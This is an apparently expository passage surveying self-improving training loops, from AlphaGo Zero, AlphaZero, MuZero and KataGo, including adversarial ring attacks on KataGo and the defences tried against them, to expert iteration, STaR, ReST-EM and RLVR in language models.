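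| Game | Training time | Overtook a champion program after | Final match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 9 hours | 4 hours (Stockfish) | 155 wins, 839 draws and 6 losses against Stockfish |
| Shogi | 12 hours | 2 hours (Elmo) | Won 91.2% against Elmo |
| Go | 13 days | 30 hours (AlphaGo Lee) | Won 61% against AlphaGo Zero |

The Go run in the final paper is much longer than the 34-hour run in the preprint. The final paper also lists the learning-rate schedule, as well as the exploration noise, as a setting that differed between games.

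The chess result corresponds to a lead of only about 52 Elo, because most of the games were draws. An earlier match, reported in the preprint, drew complaints that the conditions crippled Stockfish. ChessBase, a chess news site, describes the rerun as much fairer, with 32 gigabytes of memory for stored positions and access to endgame tables. AlphaZero also won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time. Even with equal time, it searched about 60,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 60 million, so its advantage came from choosing and evaluating positions better.

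Independent training runs reached similar strength, so the results don't depend on one lucky start. But the skill doesn't transfer between games. *Learning to Play* points out that a network trained for shogi can't play Go well. AlphaZero started training for each game from random weights, so learning chess didn't help it learn shogi faster.

### The promotion test

AlphaGo Zero tested each new network before using it to generate training games. After every 1,000 updates, the latest network played 400 games against the best network so far, with both using the full search. If the latest network won more than 55% of the games, it replaced the best network and generated the next round of training games. Otherwise, the old network continued to generate them. Each round consisted of 25,000 games.

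The 55% threshold was there to avoid promoting a network that had merely been lucky. Over 400 games, a new network that is only as strong as the current one has about a 2% chance of passing. But the test also often rejects small improvements. A 55% win rate corresponds to a lead of 35 Elo, and a network that is 20 Elo stronger would pass less than one time in five. If it failed, it would not be promoted until further training had increased its lead.

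The promotion test comes close to measuring whether the improver has improved, because it compares the old and new teachers directly. But it compares how well they play, whereas a swap test would compare how much a student learns from their games. The stronger player will often be the better teacher, but relying on the promotion test means assuming that it is.

AlphaZero has no promotion test. It continually updates a single network and always plays its training games with the latest weights, even if recent updates have made the network weaker. It beat the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days in 61% of games, a lead of about 78 Elo, so such a loop can evidently work without testing each new network. The test's effect is unclear, because AlphaZero also stopped training on eight rotated and reflected copies of each position and used twice as many positions in each update.

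### What changed in training and what people fixed

| Part of the improver | Changed during training | Fixed by people |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | The weights that guide the search | The search procedure, its constants and the number of simulations |
| Judge | Nothing in the rules | The rules of the game and the scoring |
| Problem source | The positions that came up in self-play | The starting position, the exploration noise and the way of picking moves |
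| Learning rule | Nothing in the procedure | The loss, the optimizer, the network design and the learning-rate schedule |

Almost everything in the middle column depends on the weights, since the positions come from the program's own games. The judge depends partly on the rules and partly on the weights. The rules determine who has won a finished game, but most simulations stop long before that, so the program uses the network's value output to evaluate the position. The results of finished games keep correcting that output, which makes it harder for the program to drift into rewarding itself for bad positions.

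A lot of AlphaGo Zero's strength comes from parts that people chose and that stayed fixed during training, such as the network design. Silver and colleagues trained four network designs on the same two million self-play games, so that only the design differed. Replacing AlphaGo Lee's older type of network with a residual one added more than 600 Elo, and merging its separate policy and value networks into one added about 600 more.

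In one small step, a trained network also helped improve the search used to train its successor. Before the three-day run, the researchers used an automatic optimizer to tune the constants of the search, measuring each setting by how well it played with a network from a preliminary run. Before the 40-day run, they tuned the constants again with the network from the three-day run. People set up this tuning between runs, and it adjusted a few constants without changing the design of the search. The published results don't isolate how much it helped.

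### MuZero learns the game model too

AlphaZero's search needs the rules to compute the position after each move. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019) introduced MuZero, which learns to predict the effects of moves as well. One part of its network turns the current position into a list of numbers, a second predicts how those numbers change after a move, and a third produces the policy and value. Inside the tree, the search runs entirely on these predictions and doesn't use the rules to determine the next position, the legal moves or the end of the game. The real game still supplies the legal moves at the start of each search and the final result.

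MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. It also set a new record on 57 Atari video games without a simulator to search with. One more part of the teacher changes during training than in AlphaZero, but the search procedure, the loss and the network design are still fixed.

Schrittwieser and colleagues also measured how the value of search changes over a whole MuZero training run, which the AlphaGo Zero tournament could not show. They took networks from different stages of training and tested each with different amounts of search. In Go, longer searches added a lot of strength throughout training. In the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, the benefit was much smaller but still visible throughout. Across the Atari games, the final network played well with essentially no search.

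They also trained separate Ms. Pac-Man networks with different numbers of simulations per move, then tested them all with 50. The networks trained with more simulations improved faster. Because every network used the same search in testing, the difference came from training with a stronger teacher. But as in the Hex comparison of three searches, people strengthened the teacher by giving it more computation, so the experiment doesn't show how much a later network would have strengthened it.

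A variant called MuZero Reanalyze comes closer to separating the effect of a better search from the effect of the positions searched. It searches old positions again with the latest weights, so positions from early in training get new policy targets. These new targets supplied 80% of the policy updates. With 200 million frames of play per Atari game, its median score was 731% of the human level, against 431% for the best earlier method with the same amount of play. Schrittwieser and colleagues also changed several other settings, including how often each position was reused, and did not report results for ordinary MuZero at 200 million frames. A run that searched the same old positions again with early weights would have shown how much the later weights added.

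## KataGo and the limits of a fixed learning algorithm

Researchers can give a fixed training program like AlphaZero's more computing power and measure how strong its players become. They have mostly done this with small games, where it is feasible to train hundreds of players. They can also rewrite parts of the program and test whether the new version reaches the same strength with less computing power, which they have mostly done with Go.

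### Strength and training compute in Hex

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks to play Hex on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The smallest network had a single neuron and the largest had eight layers of 1,024 neurons. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots during training and rated them from about 700 million games. The program MoHex can play perfectly on these boards, so Jones could set perfect play at zero Elo and measure how far below it each snapshot was.

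The rating in each run followed an S-shaped curve. It stayed near random play at first, then climbed, then levelled off at a height that differed between networks. For each amount of training compute, Jones took the best rating that any run had reached. This "compute frontier" rises by about 500 Elo for every tenfold increase in compute, or about 100 Elo for every 58% increase, until it flattens at perfect play.

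The frontier has no sudden jumps, and its slope is about the same on every board. The minimum compute for perfect play grows sevenfold with each step in board size, so a 9×9 board needs roughly 100,000 times as much as a 3×3 board.

If the loop were getting better at improving itself, we might expect later tenfold increases in compute to add more Elo than earlier ones, but they don't. However, the frontier covers more than one run of the loop, because the best players at high compute often have larger networks, and Jones chose the network sizes. Elo is also logarithmic. At 500 Elo per tenfold increase, ten times the compute multiplies a player's odds of winning by about 18, so the odds grow faster than the compute. Whether the returns are shrinking or growing therefore depends on the scale, even though the Elo gained per tenfold increase in compute is constant.

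Jones describes a simple model that behaves in nearly the same way. Two players each draw one random number per unit of compute, and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws wins two-thirds of the time, while a Hex player with twice the training compute wins about 70% of the time. Players in the model win more by drawing more often, without getting better at drawing. Jones says the resemblance may be a coincidence, but the model shows that steady gains of this kind don't require a better improver.

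Search at playing time can replace some of the training. Jones trained all the networks with a search of 64 positions per move, then tested some of them with searches of 1 to 512 positions. On the 9×9 board, a network with ten times as much training needed about one-fifteenth as much search to reach the same strength, until the search was down to a single position. Jones attributes this to search having to solve only the position on the board, while training has to prepare the network for all positions. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) later fitted a curve to part of these data, and the curve accurately predicted the effect of larger searches.

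### When a larger network helps

*Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (Neumann and Gros, 2022) reports similar experiments with Connect Four and Pentago. In Pentago, players try to line up five pieces and rotate a quarter of the board after each move. Neumann and Gros trained each size of network six times. With enough training, a network with ten times as many weights was about 350 Elo stronger in both games. Using ten times the compute, with the best network size for each amount of compute, added about 220 Elo. The gains stopped close to perfect play, as in Hex.

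They also found that the best use of a fixed amount of compute is to train a large network and stop long before its performance levels off. By this standard, the networks in AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero were far too small for the compute used to train them, perhaps by a factor of 100. The estimate assumes that a rule from two small games also holds for Go, chess and shogi, which nobody has established. If the rule does hold, some of the slowdown late in AlphaGo Zero's training came from the size of its network, which people had chosen and the training loop could not change.

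Larger networks don't always help, however. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, trained networks on Checkers and Oware, a game of sowing and capturing seeds. Beyond a certain size, larger networks played worse. Both games usually end with few pieces on the board, so the same simple endings come up often in the training games. In Oware, the larger networks predicted the results of these endings better, but they were worse at judging the opening, where mistakes matter more. During training, the largest network became better at judging early positions, then lost some of that ability.

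Oware networks trained with different settings reached higher ratings, so this was not the limit set by perfect play. Neumann and Gros suspect that play in early positions suffered because the player's own improvement kept changing the training targets for those positions, while the results of endings stayed nearly fixed.

### How KataGo changes the procedure

*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) introduced KataGo, a Go program that starts from random play and uses the same basic loop as AlphaZero. Wu trained it for 19 days on at most 28 graphics processors (GPUs), a total of 1.4 GPU-years. It became slightly stronger than ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication of AlphaZero, which had used 2,000 GPUs for about two weeks, or 74 GPU-years. Wu estimates that KataGo needed about 50 times less self-play computation than ELF and at least 10 times less than Leela Zero, a replication trained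 over several years on volunteers' computers.

One change in KataGo is to run a full search on a random quarter of its moves and a quick one on the rest, and to record only the fully searched positions for training. A long search gives a better policy target, but training the value output requires many finished games, since each game has only one result. With the initial settings of 600 simulations for a full search and 100 for a quick one, the average is 225 per move. The same amount of computation therefore produces about 2.7 times as many games as a full search on every move, and two-thirds as many policy targets.

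Another change separates exploration from imitation. Even with AlphaZero's exploration noise, a good but unlikely move may look bad on its first simulation and get no more. KataGo forces the search to give each move it tries a minimum number of simulations, equal to

> √(2 × the move's probability × total simulations)

The probability includes the noise. For a move with a probability of 2% in a search of 600 simulations, the minimum is about five simulations. Most of these moves are bad, and copying the visit shares into the training target would teach the network to play them. KataGo therefore subtracts the forced simulations before making the target, unless the search results justified them.

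Wu also added *global pooling* to KataGo's network. It calculates averages and maximums over the whole board and passes them to every point. In AlphaZero's network, each layer combines information from neighbouring points, so information takes many layers to cross the board. Global pooling is useful in Go because a fight in one corner can depend on threats in another.

KataGo's network also learns to predict the opponent's next move, the final score, and which player will own each point of the board, although it doesn't strictly need these predictions to choose a move. If the program loses a game because it misjudged one corner, the result alone doesn't show which part of the board was responsible. The ownership target does, so the network needs fewer games to learn from the mistake.

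Finally, Wu gave the network some hand-coded information about Go, such as which stones the opponent can capture in a ladder, a tactic AlphaGo Zero was slow to learn. These inputs make KataGo less general than AlphaZero, though it still learns its strategy from its own games.

Wu tested the changes by removing one at a time in runs of about two days. The full program reached 1,329 Elo on the scale used for these runs. The last column shows how much self-play computation each reduced program needed to reach the same strength, as a multiple of what the full program needed.

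| Left out | Part of the improver | Elo lost | Compute needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed search lengths | Teacher | 87 | 1.37× |
| Forced simulations and their removal from targets | Teacher | 53 | 1.25× |
| Global pooling | Learning rule | 176 | 1.60× |
| Predicting the opponent's move | Learning rule | 74 | 1.30× |
| Predicting ownership and score | Learning rule | 190 | 1.65× |
| Go-specific inputs and shortcuts | Mostly learning rule | 161 | 1.55× |

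Multiplying the six factors gives about 9, well short of the 50-fold reduction in compute. Wu suspects that 9 is too low because several of the changes were still becoming more useful when the short runs ended. He attributes some of the rest of the gap to engineering. KataGo also started with a small network and moved to larger ones during training, but these tests didn't measure the effect of doing so.

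### Compute to equal strength

The last column of the table is a useful measure of a learning procedure. If C(S) is the compute a procedure needs to reach strength S, the saving from a new procedure is

> saving at S = C_old(S) / C_new(S)

Wu's tests are close to a swap test. Both procedures start from random weights, and the one that needs less compute to reach the same result is the better improver. Comparing compute also works near a game's ceiling, where a much better procedure may gain only a few Elo points but still reach the same strength with less compute.

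The saving can depend on the playing strength at which one measures it. Global pooling, forced simulations and predicting the opponent's move made little difference early in Wu's runs and more later, so a test stopped after a few hours would have underestimated their benefit. The measure also leaves out the resources spent finding the new procedure, including those spent on failed experiments. This matters for recursive self-improvement because a system that improves its own learning rule has to spend those resources.

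According to KataGo's published run history, Wu's 19-day run passed an earlier seven-day run in three and a half days. A third run, which began in December 2019, passed the 19-day run in 12 to 14 days with the same number of GPUs. The third run learned an estimated 1.5 to 2 times as efficiently as the second. KataGo's improver therefore got better from run to run, but its developers made the changes. Machines can also search for learning rules, but KataGo's loop does not.

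The third run also shows how a fixed setting can limit a self-play loop. Its largest network barely improved over four weeks of self-play, from a rating of 1,687 on day 117 to 1,690 on day 145. The developers then cut the learning rate in two steps to about a seventh of its previous value, and by day 157 the rating was 1,919. They had also been experimenting with outside data, but the run history attributes the large gains to the learning rate.

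With the smaller updates that followed the learning rate cut, the network could still get much stronger from similar data. The plateau before the cut might have suggested that more self-play would help little, but a plateau by itself doesn't show which part of the improver is responsible. A low learning rate isn't necessarily better throughout training, since smaller updates also make learning slower.

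KataGo's public run, which began in November 2020, is an even weaker test of a fixed algorithm. It has produced more than 106 million training games, but the procedure changed along the way. According to KataGo's training site, the developers replaced the tree search with a graph search in 2022, introduced new network designs in 2023 and 2024, and moved self-play to transformers, the type of network behind most language models, in August 2026. The run's rating curve therefore combines the effects of more self-play and better procedures.

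### Weak players that beat KataGo

All these ratings measure strength against particular opponents. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent specifically to beat KataGo. It played against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving on to stronger ones with more search. It learned only from its own side of the games, and its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

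The first such adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early under the scoring rules used for computer Go. This worked only when KataGo used little or no search, and a simple rule about passing stopped it completely. The researchers then trained a second adversary against a version with that rule. This adversary lets KataGo build a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds and captures it. KataGo often estimates its chance of winning at 99% until a move or so before the capture.

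The second adversary won 97% of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 simulations per move, a setting at which KataGo is far stronger than humans. With ten million simulations, which can take over an hour per move on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% as much compute as training KataGo. Human amateurs easily beat the adversary, so it had not become a better Go player. Since the adversary beats KataGo and KataGo beats professionals, a single Elo rating for each player cannot describe all these results.

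The weakness extends beyond one network. Without further training, the adversary won 6% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF, far more than such a weak player should. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from the game records and, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online.

More search helps only partly. If the network wrongly evaluates a ring of stones as safe, the search must reach the capture to correct the error. Self-play may not correct it either, because both sides use the same network. Both treat the ring as safe, so one doesn't protect it, the other doesn't attack it, and the game ends without the capture that would have exposed the error.

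KataGo's training games were already more varied than AlphaZero's because Wu had included handicap games, odd openings and deliberately bad moves, mainly to make the program more useful for analysing human games. According to *Updates and a New Run*, a blog post from Jane Street, the trading firm where Wu worked, KataGo played well from far behind, while other AlphaZero-style programs played badly. But this random variety did not prepare KataGo for a plan that almost no sensible player would try.

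### Attempts at defence

After Wang and colleagues published their attack, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of the training games from positions with such rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning when KataGo used even a small search. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the new network, it used a slightly different ring to win 47% of games against KataGo with 4,096 simulations.

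*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence after KataGo's developers had used it for longer. A new version of the ring attack won 56% of games against the May 2024 network, even when KataGo used 65,536 simulations per move. Another adversary won 91% of games against the December 2023 network, which used 512 simulations per move, by inducing it to give away two stones for nothing.

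Another experiment was an arms race of nine rounds. In each round, KataGo trained against the latest adversary until its results stopped improving, and the adversary then trained against the new KataGo. Unlike ordinary self-play, this trains KataGo against an opponent that looks for its weaknesses. With a modest search, the final KataGo beat the adversaries from earlier rounds, but the last adversary still won 42% of games even when KataGo used 65,536 simulations. A separately trained adversary won 81% when KataGo used 512 simulations but only 4% when it used 4,096, so the arms race did make new attacks harder.

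For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer and trained it on its own games. One theory had been that the usual network fails on large rings of stones because it relies on nearby points to judge whether stones are safe. But the transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly, still lost 78% of games to a ring attack adapted to it. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining cause, but they can't rule out a more general weakness of neural networks because they didn't train an equally strong program without self-play.

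Once someone has found a gap, extra training can often close it. KataGo's *Extra Networks* include one for 9×9 boards that trained on many positions the main networks had badly misjudged. It became one of the strongest at that size but lost its ability to evaluate positions on other board sizes. Finding the gaps takes a lot of compute. In the arms race, training the adversaries took 18 times as much compute as training KataGo to resist them. Tseng and colleagues suggest looking for ways to find attacks with less compute, or training against a population of different players instead of copies of one.

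## Language models trained on their own checked answers

Expert iteration also works for language models, without a board game or a search tree. The model writes several answers to each question in a training set, a checker keeps the correct ones, and the model trains on them before the next round. In mathematics the checker usually compares the final answer with an answer key, and in programming it runs the code on test cases.

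The policy is now the language model, and the judge is usually the answer key or the tests. In some systems the judge is instead a proof checker or another model. The problem source is usually a fixed list of questions that people collected, though some systems let a model write them. The learning rule is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new examples. The teacher is the model plus repeated sampling and checking, which replace tree search.

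### One round with eight samples

A language model picks each word at random according to its probabilities, so it can give different answers to the same question. Suppose a model answers each of 1,000 questions correctly 20% of the time and writes eight answers to each. The chance that at least one of the eight is correct is

> 1 − (1 − 0.2)⁸ = 0.83

Of the 8,000 answers, about 1,600 are correct, and they cover about 832 questions. These answers, with their reasoning, become the training set, and the other 168 questions contribute nothing. If training raises the model's accuracy to 30%, the same procedure yields about 2,400 correct answers from the next 8,000, covering about 942 questions.

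An average of 20% can hide large differences between questions. If the model gets half the questions right 40% of the time and never gets the other half right, it still produces 1,600 correct answers, but they cover only about 492 questions. More sampling could raise that to at most 500. The model can improve on the harder half only if what it learns from the easier half carries over.

A program that checks only the final answer also accepts answers reached by bad reasoning. On five-option multiple-choice questions, a model that guesses at random is right 20% of the time, so it too would add 1,600 answers to the training set, all lucky guesses.

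On the training questions, this teacher keeps only correct answers, so a model that imitated it perfectly would jump from 20% to 100% on the covered questions in one round. It is harder to learn something that works on new questions, which have no answer key. AlphaZero's search needs only the rules of the game, so it can improve a move in any position. It also compares alternatives partway through a game, while repeated sampling completes each answer and then checks only whether it was right.

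The essay *AI Cannibalism Can Be Good* argues that a model can learn from its own selected answers because they contain extra computation, even when they contain no new information. Training on the best of *n* samples teaches a model to do in one attempt what it previously needed *n* attempts to do. An answer key adds only a little information, since picking one answer out of eight conveys at most three bits.

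### STaR and the problems it never solved

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied this loop to GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion weights. They showed the model a few worked examples, had it write out its reasoning and one answer for each training question, and kept the attempts with correct answers. They then fine-tuned the original GPT-J on those attempts and used the fine-tuned model to write the next round's answers.

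This loop stops improving the model when the model stops solving new training problems, because failed attempts add no training data. Zelikman and colleagues therefore took each question the model failed, gave it the correct answer as a hint, and asked for reasoning that led to that answer. They then removed the hint and trained the model on the reasoning as if the model had produced it unaided.

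| Test | GPT-J with worked examples | GPT-J fine-tuned on answers alone | STaR without hints | STaR with hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 36.6% | 60.0% | 68.8% | 72.5% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.1% | 5.8% | 10.1% | 10.7% |

On CommonsenseQA, STaR nearly matched a version of GPT-3 about 30 times larger, which scored 73.0%. On GSM8K, hints added little. After 36 rounds of the loop without them, only 25% of the training questions had a correct solution in the training set.

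With hints, the model's accuracy on two-digit addition problems rose from under 1% to 32% after one round, and its overall accuracy on problems of one to five digits reached 89.5% after 16 rounds. Without hints, the model generally had to become good at sums of one length before it improved at the next, much as the stone game's table improved row by row.

Zelikman and colleagues also tried making the sampling more random instead of using hints. This made the models worse because it produced more answers that were correct despite wrong reasoning.

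### ReST-EM and where its gains stopped

*Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) ran a similar loop, called ReST-EM, on Google's much larger PaLM 2 models. In each round, the model wrote 32 solutions to each of 7,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset, or 64 to each of 2,342 programming problems from APPS. The researchers kept at most ten correct solutions per problem. Without this cap, a MATH problem the model solves 90% of the time would supply about 29 solutions, while one it solves 5% of the time would supply one or two.

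The largest model, PaLM 2-L, gained 6.34 points on MATH, most of them in the first round. Its accuracy was 41% after the second round and 41.9% after the third. On APPS, accuracy on new problems fell in the second round. Accuracy on the training problems rose steadily on both datasets, so Singh and colleagues suspect the models were overfitting, meaning they learned the particular training problems instead of how to solve new ones.

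They also tested whether the later rounds were needed by collecting three times as many solutions from the original model and training on them in a single round, which gave 40.3%. This is close to a frozen-improver control, because the teacher was never updated. Updating the teacher added about 1.6 points, so most of the gain on MATH came from solutions that the original model could already find.

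ReST-EM also comes close to a swap test, because every round fine-tunes the original model again. The round-two student was trained on solutions from the round-one model, and the round-three student was trained on solutions from the round-two model. Both teachers generated the same number of solutions, and the later teacher's student scored 0.9 points higher on MATH. On APPS, the student of the round-one model did worse than the student of the original model. These were single runs, and in another test, accuracy dropped slightly when the number of training questions doubled from 2,000 to 4,000, so a difference of 0.9 points could easily be noise.

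### Reinforcement learning with checked rewards

Many later systems use *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, or RLVR. The model still writes several answers to each question, and a checker still marks them. But the weights change after every batch of questions, and the model learns from its wrong answers as well as its right ones.

Zelikman and colleagues show how close the two methods are. To raise the expected number of correct answers as fast as possible, one should change the weights in the direction given by the average, over the model's own samples, of

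> 1[answer is correct] · ∇ log p(reasoning and answer | question)

The symbol ∇ log p stands for the change in the weights that makes a sample more likely. The first factor is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so wrong answers drop out, as they would with a filter. STaR approximates this rule by taking many training steps on one batch of answers. According to Singh and colleagues, ReST-EM differs from standard reinforcement learning mainly in when the data is collected. ReST-EM collects a whole round of data with the previous round's model, while standard reinforcement learning always uses the latest model.

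GRPO, a popular version of RLVR, weights each answer by its reward minus the average reward for all sampled answers to the same question, divided by their standard deviation. If two of eight answers are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the question, as in STaR without hints. The weights are also zero if all eight are correct.

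### The gap between checking and generating

In *Hex*, the expert's lead over the apprentice limited how much one round could add. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define a similar quantity for language models that check their own answers. The *generation-verification gap* is

> gap = accuracy after filtering or reweighting by the checker − accuracy of all the answers

Suppose 20% of a model's answers are correct, and it accepts 60% of its correct answers and 15% of its wrong ones. The correct answers it keeps make up 12% of all its answers, and the wrong ones it keeps make up another 12%. Half of the kept answers are therefore correct, which is 30 points higher than the model's original accuracy. If it accepted correct and wrong answers at the same rate, this gap would be zero and training on the kept answers would be pointless. One round of training improves the model's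 accuracy by at least the gap, minus any accuracy it loses by imitating the kept answers imperfectly.

Song and colleagues measured the gap in several families of models. Very small models had almost none. With the more reliable ways of checking, the gap as a share of the remaining errors grew with the computing power used to pretrain the model. On trivia questions, the gap was under one point at every model size, presumably because a model that doesn't know a fact can't check it either. Only the largest models gained from checking their answers to small Sudoku puzzles, even though such answers are easy to check in principle. One 72-billion-parameter model solved 8.8% of the puzzles, and filtering raised that by 17 points.

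The researchers then ran the loop for several rounds on GSM8K, with models from 7 to 72 billion weights. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, about equally fast at every size. A larger model may therefore start with a larger gap, but the loop closes it without opening a new one. In Hex, by contrast, rebuilding the expert around the better network opened a new lead of several hundred points.

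An answer key distinguishes correct answers from incorrect ones however good the model becomes. Training with a key is limited by the problems the model never solves and by the difficulty of applying what it learns to new problems.

### Sharpening

Like the essay on AI cannibalism, *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) starts from the premise that self-training can't create information, so any improvement must come from knowledge already in the model but hard to get out. Huang and colleagues call the process *sharpening*, because it moves probability towards the responses the model itself rates highest.

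In the simplest case, the rating is just the log of the probability that the original model gives to a whole response. A training method that rewards this rating, but penalizes departures from the original model with strength β, has the exact solution

> new probability ∝ (old probability)^(1 + 1/β)

With β = 1, training squares every probability and rescales the results to add up to one. This sharpening helps when the model's most likely response is right and hurts when it is a common mistake. Suppose the correct response has a probability of 20% and 40 wrong responses have 2% each. Squaring raises the correct one to 71%. But if one wrong response has 50%, the correct one 20%, and 15 others 2% each, the correct response falls to 14%.

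Huang and colleagues found that the first case is common enough to be useful. Across a range of models and tasks, picking the most probable of 50 sampled responses often beat the usual method of choosing the most probable word at each step. They also proved that training on filtered samples works when the original model gives good responses enough probability, a condition they call coverage. Reinforcement learning can succeed with less coverage, but only if it deliberately explores unlikely responses.

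An answer key prevents the second kind of failure when at least one of the sampled responses is correct, but often none are if the model rarely finds the right answer. If it finds the right answer 2% of the time, a sample of eight responses will contain no correct ones in 85% of cases.

### Why gains can speed up and then stop

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula*, study how much data gets past the checker. A more accurate model gets more answers accepted, and more accepted answers help to make the next model more accurate. If the current accuracy is x, they prove that the next round's accuracy is, with high probability, at least

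> F(x) = 1 − γ − K / √(x − e)

Here γ is the share of exceptionally hard questions, and K and e shrink as the number of training questions grows. For example, if γ and e are zero and K is 0.2, a model that starts at 5% has guaranteed accuracies of 11%, 38%, 68%, 76% and 77% after successive rounds. The gain per round grows from 6 points to 29 before shrinking to 1. A model that starts at 3% has no guarantee of improving.

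These are lower bounds, not predictions, but they show how a fixed procedure could produce gains that look like compounding. The model gets more training examples as it improves, but this effect fades once it solves most of the questions.

The theory also covers the order of the questions. Liu and colleagues compare training from easy to hard, with one round at each level of difficulty, to training for the same number of rounds on an even mixture of levels. The easy-to-hard order has the better guarantee if the levels differ moderately in difficulty, there are enough questions, and the starting model is good enough. Training on easier questions then lets the model solve more of the hard ones later. Experiments on a graph puzzle and on mathematics problems agreed with the theory. People chose the order here, unlike in AlphaZero's self-play.

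### Does the training add abilities?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether RLVR teaches models to solve new problems or only makes them quicker at solving problems they could already solve. They used *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* answers is correct. The RLVR-trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models they were trained from overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. In one run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

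Training can raise a model's average pass@1 while lowering its average pass@256. Suppose a base model solves one problem in 30% of attempts and another in 2%, and training changes these rates to 80% and 0.01%. Average pass@1 rises from 16% to 40%, but average pass@256 falls from almost 100% to about 51%, because the trained model will rarely solve the second problem even in 256 attempts.

Yue and colleagues also found that a base model could solve nearly all the competition problems that its trained version solved. The base model gave high probability to the trained model's solutions too, though the researchers tested this on only two problems. One base model produced at least one solution with valid reasoning for 24 of the 25 very hard GSM8K problems it solved, so lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base models' success. In contrast, training on solutions from a stronger model raised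 pass@k at every *k*, so the measure can detect new abilities.

The pattern isn't universal. In the ReST-EM experiments, the fine-tuned PaLM 2-L beat its base model at every *k* that Singh and colleagues tested.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) reply more directly in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. A model that solves a problem once in eight attempts is practically certain to solve it in 256, so more training on that problem can't raise pass@256. But the training still concentrates probability on a few solutions, which can make other problems harder to solve. A fall in pass@256 could therefore hide real gains. When Chen and colleagues updated a model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's. They gave each wrong answer a reward of −1, so training on eight failures still made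 those wrong answers less likely.

They also report that during ordinary training the model became able to solve some problems the base model had failed 256 times, but lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. The newly solved problems are weaker evidence than they may seem, because a model with a 0.1% chance of solving a problem will fail 256 times in a row about 77% of the time. The base model could probably have solved some of these problems with more attempts.

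Another reply is that earlier training runs were too short or too small. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) makes the case for prolonged training, but progress sometimes stopped, and in one case scores on programming problems dropped sharply. The researchers had to step in and adjust the learning rule to get training going again. They reset the optimizer and the reference model, an earlier copy that the training penalizes the model for departing from.

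In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a trillion-parameter model and found two stages. In the first, which they call discovery, the range of problems the model could solve expanded. In the second, longer stage, which they call sharpening, the model refined its policy within that range. They suggest that each side of the dispute had described one of these stages. But they say even discovery opens up "dormant pathways", which is consistent with the view that the base model already had the ability in some form.

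Studies have found mixed evidence on whether this training changes models internally. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features that made no measurable contribution to reasoning early in training but a significant one by the end. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that training changed the model's outputs but not its internal representations of arithmetic errors. The two results are compatible, since a model could gain a few new features without changing how it represents errors.

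As of late 2026, RLVR seems able to sometimes extend what a model can solve, but most of the improvement in an ordinary run still seems to be sharpening. According to *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), training helps on problems where the model's most common answer is correct and does harm where the model produces the correct answer only rarely.

When a language model trains on its own checked answers, the improver is the model sampled repeatedly, with a checker to pick out the correct answers. This improver can get worse even as the model gets better at single attempts. In one of the runs by Chen and colleagues, pass@1 on two difficult benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% between the fifth and the twentieth pass through the training data, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. If the later model were used to generate the next round's training data, it would solve fewer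 problems of this kind. In AlphaGo Zero, by contrast, the search that guided training got stronger as the network improved.

### Accuracy that rises and then collapses

More training can also hurt pass@1. Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, trained Qwen-2.5-7B on programming problems with REINFORCE, the simple method that lost to expert iteration in Hex. Accuracy rose from 25% to 81% in the first 50 steps, then fell to nearly zero by step 200. The problems and tests stayed the same throughout, so changes in them can't explain the collapse. Lin suggests that training first strengthens useful behaviors and then narrows the model to a few brittle patterns.

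Lin did the 200-step run only once, but the pattern recurred in repeated runs with two sizes of model, each trained in ten consecutive stages of 20 steps. The 7-billion-weight model ended with an average accuracy of 11.8%. Stopping each stage soon after the expected peak, and starting the next from the best version so far, raised this to 22.2%. Replacing REINFORCE with GRPO gave 20.7%, although accuracy still fell by about 17 points from peak to end within each stage. Combining GRPO with early stopping gave only 17.0%, because one of the three runs collapsed in its last stage.

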